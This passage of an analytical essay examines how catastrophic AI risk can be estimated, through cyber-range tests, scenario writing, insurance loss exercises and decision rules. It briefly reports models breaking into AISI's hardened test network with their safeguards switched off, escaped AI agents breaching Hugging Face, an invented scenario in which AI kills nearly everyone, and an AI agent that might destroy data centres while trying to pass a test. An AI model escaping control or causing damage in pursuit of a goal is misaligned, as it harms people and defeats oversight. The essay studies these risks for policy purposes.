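However, the average speed of adoption does not limit the speed of an attack. A criminal can start using an AI system on the day of its release, even if a hospital spends two years approving it. In late 2026 some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Slow adoption can even make such attacks worse if defenders start using new tools later than attackers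 do or are slow to replace old software.

AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model before anyone outside has access to it. According to The Indian Express, METR attributed much of the acceleration at Anthropic to models the company had not released. If an AI system became dangerous during this internal use, the slow pace of change in hospitals and factories would offer little protection.

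The argument is therefore strongest for accidents in ordinary businesses. It also gives a reason to expect any gradual disempowerment to take a long time, but it doesn't show that people would use the time to stop it.

### How long an estimate stays valid

Even an accurate assessment can soon go out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the systems try to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range with a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

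AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

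The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. The result does not show that AI can break into any well-defended company, but AISI regards it as a lower limit on what the models can do, because larger budgets or human guidance could improve their performance.

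The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This would include the ransomware estimates based on the AI systems of October 2025.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a safety margin can disappear. If a risk doubles every $d$ months, a limit set $M$ times above the current level lasts for

$$T = d \, \log_2 M$$

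In December 2025, the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If risk grew at the same rate, it would reach a limit set at ten times the current level in about 27 months, or in about 13 if the pace doubled. Nobody has shown that risk grows in proportion to task length, and results from the cyber ranges suggest that it may rise in steps. For example, a company that tested its network against GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no successful attacks, but the next generation of models might have broken in every time.

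More frequent assessments help only if they keep up with the models. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl judged a yearly safety report too slow and began publishing updates between editions. Even these updates may be too slow for models that companies use internally. When METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, the company had already finished training two newer ones.

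## How scenario analysis treats what cannot be quantified

When an estimate may be out of date within months, or nobody can make one, planners often write scenarios instead, which are accounts of how events could unfold. They can work out what would follow from an attack on the banks, and who would have to respond, without claiming to know how likely the attack is. They can also find gaps in preparation, as a hospital might discover during a fire drill that its back stairs are locked.

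In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) recommends that US government agencies use scenarios for catastrophes whose probability they cannot estimate with reasonable confidence. Federal guidance from 2003 already told agencies to present several plausible scenarios in such cases, but it did not explain how to write them or how to use the results.

### Forecasts, contrasting futures and worst cases

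The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. Its five authors started from the present and wrote what they thought most likely to happen in each period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and began again. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 exercises in which people played the parts of governments and companies, and comments from more than 100 readers. The story ended with AI systems killing nearly everyone in 2030. The authors also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second ending in which a company slows down and people keep control. The severity of each outcome follows from the plot. *AI 2027* shows how one chain of events could lead to extinction, but it doesn't give the probability of either ending or of smaller disasters.

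In October 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. It chose five uncertainties, including how capable AI would become and who would control it, and gave each scenario a different combination of answers. In one, AI disappoints, and in another, a company releases what appears to be a general intelligence. The office described the harms in words and gave no probabilities, because it wanted policymakers to check whether a policy that worked in one scenario would fail in another.

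Climate scientists have taken this method further. As Farber explains, the UN's climate panel uses a standard set of scenarios that differ in how far countries cooperate and whether they put economic growth or the environment first. Modellers combine these with separate pathways for greenhouse gases. They found that only some of the scenarios are compatible with keeping warming to 1.5°C. This finding is useful, and it did not depend on judging which scenario was likely.

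The UK's National Risk Register uses a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials discard the highly unlikely ones. For a pandemic, the 2023 edition gave up to 840,000 deaths in the UK. Officials score each case from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for several kinds of impact. The top score for deaths starts just above 1,000, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 840,000.

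A reasonable worst case leaves out anything worse that officials consider too unlikely, so it is not an upper limit on severity, though it is easy to mistake for one. For AI, officials would have little basis for judging what is too unlikely. They can also pick the wrong case. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because planners had concentrated on influenza.

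### Costing an attack that never happened

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Afterwards, insurers generally stopped covering terrorism because they thought the risk too high for the premiums they charged, according to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. In 2002 Congress passed a law that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to paying part of very large losses.

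Insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but they have few large terrorist attacks to learn from. Since 2017 the US Treasury has therefore asked them each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In 2024 it chose a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. Carpenter and colleagues, who reproduce the Treasury's text, point out that no such attack had happened in Atlanta or any other city. The text specifies the street corner, the time (11 a.m. on 19 September 2023), the wind speed and direction, and an area of contamination stretching about 10 kilometres from the blast.

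Each insurer could look up its policies in that area and work out what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and employees' medical care. The estimates in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) total about $10.1 billion. The table also includes two later exercises from the office's 2026 report of the same name.

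| Year of exercise | Place of the invented attack | Insured loss | Federal share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2026 | Data centres in Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The Treasury asks insurers to estimate the losses from each attack, not its likelihood. Insurers can do this because the Treasury specifies the area of damage, and the buildings, workers and policies inside it already exist. Losses from an AI system that had escaped its operators would be much harder to estimate, because nobody could map the limits of the damage. The Ashburn exercise comes closer to this problem because it combined a physical attack with a cyberattack. Insurers put the cyber losses at about $12.9 billion, eight times the losses from damaged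 property and injured workers.

### Combining stories with estimates

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI that would also estimate probabilities. They call it "dark speculation", and it works as follows:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story about one AI catastrophe. The story sets out who acts, in what order and in what circumstances.
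2. A separate group of underwriters (the people who assess and price risks for insurers) estimates how likely the event is within a stated period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates and publishes them with the story.
5. The agency writes another story and the process repeats, until a further round would cost more than it is expected to be worth.

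In one of Carpenter and colleagues' sample stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 passengers travel in the contaminated cars. Setting out the steps shows where somebody could intervene. For example, the AI company might notice the request, or security agencies might check laboratories for the materials. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to contain at least one such turning point, so that a government can use them to prevent harm as well as measure it.

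In Carpenter and colleagues' model, writing a story about an event moves it from unimagined to imagined, and the event becomes observed if it happens. The Hugging Face breach, for example, moved an attack on a company by escaped AI agents from imagined to observed. Events never move back, because the model assumes that people forget nothing.

The agency's combined figure is called the process-knowable risk estimate. If $\hat\lambda_k$ is the estimated yearly rate of one kind of event and $\hat\xi_k$ is its estimated average loss, the expected loss per year is

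$$\sum_{\text{observed}} \hat\lambda_k \hat\xi_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \hat\lambda_k \hat\xi_k$$

Suppose AI agents break into companies twice a year and do $50 million of damage each time, for a total of $100 million a year. Underwriters then read a story about an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. They put its chance at one in 200 per year and its cost at $20 billion, which adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who used only the record of past events would report half the total. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance that this analyst would think of the grid attack without reading the story. If that chance is 30 per cent, the analyst's estimate is $70 million too low on average.

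A risk estimate built from scenarios tends to rise as writers think of new kinds of catastrophe, even if the world has become no more dangerous. A minister comparing this year's estimate with last year's would need to know how many scenarios went into each.

The paper is less clear about how to combine several stories in the same category, because its formulas add the expected losses in one place and average them in another. An agency should add them if the stories describe ten different attacks, but average them if they describe ten versions of one attack. If each story has a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, adding gives an expected loss of $100 million a year, while averaging gives $10 million.

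#### What the model assumes

The model's proofs require more than a finite average loss. They use a moment-generating function, which gives a distribution's average, spread and other measures of shape. Losses with a power-law tail have no usable moment-generating function unless they are capped. The model therefore either excludes the heavy tails that matter most for catastrophes or relies on a cap set outside it, such as the world's population.

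The model also assumes that events arrive at a steady average rate, whatever has happened before. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may cluster, for instance after criminals discover a new method, and that damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. They argue that speculation would still improve the estimates and that analysts could modify the model to allow for such links. This is plausible for the average loss, but ignoring the links would understate the chance of several disasters at once.

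The model also assumes that underwriters' errors about the size of losses cancel out on average. Errors that come from a shared mistake would not cancel, and nobody could detect them without a real disaster. By design, the model leaves out slow changes in risk, so it would miss a gradual loss of human influence.

### Detail, blind spots and missing stories

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely even though it becomes less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though relations could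 also break down without an invasion. If a long scenario has 20 steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening as written given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has only about a 1 per cent chance of coming true.

Carpenter and colleagues reply that separating the writers from the underwriters lets the underwriters be sceptical. The underwriters can then give a frightening story a very low probability. Separation should help, since the underwriters have no stake in the story, but reading it could still sway their estimates. The Treasury's exercises provide no evidence either way, because insurers never have to give a probability. An agency could ask the underwriters for the probability of any attack of that general type before showing them the story, then reject any estimate for the story that is higher.

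The underwriters would also have to decide what counts as the event. An attack on that exact corner of Atlanta at 11 a.m. had practically no chance of happening. A similar attack somewhere in the city that year was more likely, and one in any American city was more likely still. Detail therefore helps underwriters estimate the cost but makes the probability harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop on risk models similarly warned that finer detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data behind it are poor.

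Carpenter and colleagues concede that if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, the process can exaggerate a risk enough to trigger an unjustified ban. They think this is more likely in the early rounds, when one inflated estimate has more influence on the result. They also warn regulators against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined a world-ending scenario.

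Scenario writers may also share blind spots. They tend to think of events that resemble past ones, make good drama or belong to their own field. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, and they recommend varied teams and outside audits. New scenarios do make the list longer, but they don't necessarily improve decisions based on it. If nine out of ten scenarios concern biological weapons because most of the writers are biologists, a government may spend too little on protecting its power grid.

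The number of scenarios analysts have written does not show how many they have missed. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where researchers have catalogued attacks for years. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many already have marks. By the same logic, if two teams each wrote 20 scenarios and had ten in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, of which the teams had found 30. But this works only if the teams think independently. Teams with the same blind spots would have more scenarios in common, so the calculation would underestimate how many were missing.

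Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no set of scenarios will cover every event, and that people who have gone through many rounds of scenario analysis may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined.

### Features that nobody can measure

Even a well-written scenario includes things that have no agreed measure, such as lost trust in government or the difficulty of regaining control. Analysts handle these in several ways, and each way hides something.

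| What the analyst does | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feature out | Legal claims in the Atlanta exercise | The size of the missing part |
| Uses a proxy | Apollo Research's use of dollars for persistence | Cases where the proxy and the feature differ |
| Ranks it | Scores from 1 to 5 in the UK's risk register | The distance between ranks |
| Describes it in words | "Meaningful uplift" for makers of biological weapons | Disagreement about what the words mean |
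| Gives a range | $500,000 to $7 billion for a reactor accident | Which part of the range is likely |

The Treasury left legal claims out of the Atlanta exercise because insurers could not reasonably project who would sue whom after a terrorist attack. The Federal Insurance Office acknowledges this and notes that such claims made up 12 per cent of the losses from the 2001 attacks. The same share in Atlanta would add about $1.4 billion. The omission is sensible, but a reader who sees only the $10.1 billion total will in effect count the claims as zero.

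Arithmetic on ranks can mislead. Suppose that on a five-point scale, levels 2 to 5 stand for about 10, 100, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. One safety plan lowers two risks from level 3 to level 2, and another lowers a single risk from level 5 to level 4. A committee that adds up the levels will prefer the first plan because it removes two points instead of one. But if all three disasters happen, the first plan saves about 180 lives and the second about 99,000.

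Limits expressed in words avoid false precision and may be the only option for a harm such as lost trust, but they are harder to enforce than numerical ones. Jackson and colleagues think that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern about biological weapons but is too vague for regulators to apply consistently. Two companies could test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether the help it gave was meaningful.

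The damage range for a reactor accident comes from a study that the US government commissioned before Congress passed a nuclear insurance law in 1957. The study also estimated between zero and 3,400 deaths. In most of the accidents it considered, total losses would probably not have exceeded a few hundred million dollars. The midpoint of the damage range, about $3.5 billion, would have overstated the usual loss roughly tenfold.

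### Choosing without a probability

A government may have to decide even when its scenarios have no probabilities. The simplest rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Farber calls this a blunt tool, especially when precaution is expensive, because it ignores an option's possible benefits.

A gentler rule gives some weight to the best outcome as well. If $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how cautious the government is, each option's score is

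$$\alpha \times \text{worst outcome} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best outcome}$$

Farber favours this rule because it reduces the decision to three questions that politicians and the public can understand. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

In an invented example, a government must decide who may use an AI system that can design medicines but could also help attackers. The table shows the net gain, in billions of dollars, in three possible futures, followed by the score at three levels of caution.

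| Option | No misuse | Some misuse | Severe misuse | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | −20 | −400 | **75** | −50 | −300 |
| Release to vetted users | 60 | 20 | −50 | 54.5 | **27** | −28 |
| Keep it in the laboratory | 0 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −3 | **−8** |

Releasing the system to vetted users is the best policy for any $\alpha$ between about 0.1 and 0.6, so ministers who cannot agree on one value might still agree on the policy. A very optimistic government would instead release the system to everyone, and a very cautious one would keep it in the laboratory.

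The rule still requires a judgement about likelihood. A government that sets $\alpha$ at 0.3 acts as if severe misuse had a 30 per cent chance, the best outcome had a 70 per cent chance, and no other outcome were possible. The score also depends on the worst case anyone has thought of. If a researcher showed that thieves could steal the system from a vetted user and do $200 billion of damage, the score at 0.3 for giving vetted users access would fall from 27 to −18, and keeping the system in the laboratory would become the best choice.

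Extinction is a more serious problem. If analysts include it as the worst outcome of a general release and treat it as infinitely bad, any weight $\alpha$ above zero on the worst outcome rules out the release. Farber avoids this by limiting his questions to outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, but judging plausibility requires at least a rough idea of probability.

Farber also defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes when the odds are unknown. In a well-known experiment, people prefer to bet on an urn they know is half red and half blue rather than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. This looks irrational in a laboratory, but in real situations, complete disagreement between two expert models may mean that nobody understands the situation and that the truth lies outside both.

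#### Policies that do tolerably well

Another approach is to look for a policy that performs acceptably across many futures, even if it is the best in none of them. Suppose the government in the table will not accept a loss above $60 billion in any future. That rules out general release. Of the two options that stay within this limit, release to vetted users does better in two of the three futures.

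Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a computer-assisted version called Robust Decision Making. As Farber describes it, analysts run each policy through hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of futures with different assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, redesign the policy and run it again. For example, if vetted release failed mainly in futures where users were slow to report a theft, the government could require them to report thefts within a day.

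A policy that succeeds in 940 futures out of 1,000 does not have a 94 per cent chance of success, because the analysts chose the futures and may have included too many easy ones. The method also needs a computer model to calculate how each policy would perform. Analysts could build a reasonable one for phishing, but for loss of control they would have to invent most of the relationships in it.

Farber concludes that no single method suits every case, and asks agencies to explain which one they used and why.

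### Who pays and how much harm is done

Government guarantees, like insurance contracts, contain firm numerical limits, but these cap the payments and not the harm.

Under the American terrorism programme, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its relevant premiums from the year before. Above that, the government pays 80 per cent and the insurer pays the rest. According to the Federal Insurance Office, the government and all insurers together pay no more than $100 billion a year. If an attack caused $300 billion of insured losses, the victims would have to cover the other $200 billion themselves or ask Congress for it.

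Other businesses may end up paying the government's share. In the Atlanta exercise, the Treasury would later have recovered 140 per cent of its $4.5 billion in payments, or about $6.3 billion, through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders.

Nuclear power has a similar arrangement. After an accident at an American plant, the operator's insurance pays the first $500 million of the public's claims, and the owners of all 94 reactors share the cost above that, up to a limit. The total available was about $16.1 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Insurance Office. The limit on liability made it possible to insure the industry, but it has no effect on how far radiation would spread.

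The terrorism programme would probably not pay for damage caused by a loss of control. The law covers violent or dangerous acts by individuals who are trying to coerce the American public or influence the government. If terrorists destroyed the data centres in Ashburn, the Treasury could certify the attack and share the cost. If an AI agent did the same damage while trying to pass a test, with nobody directing it, the insurers would bear the loss, or the owners and their customers would if the policies excluded it.
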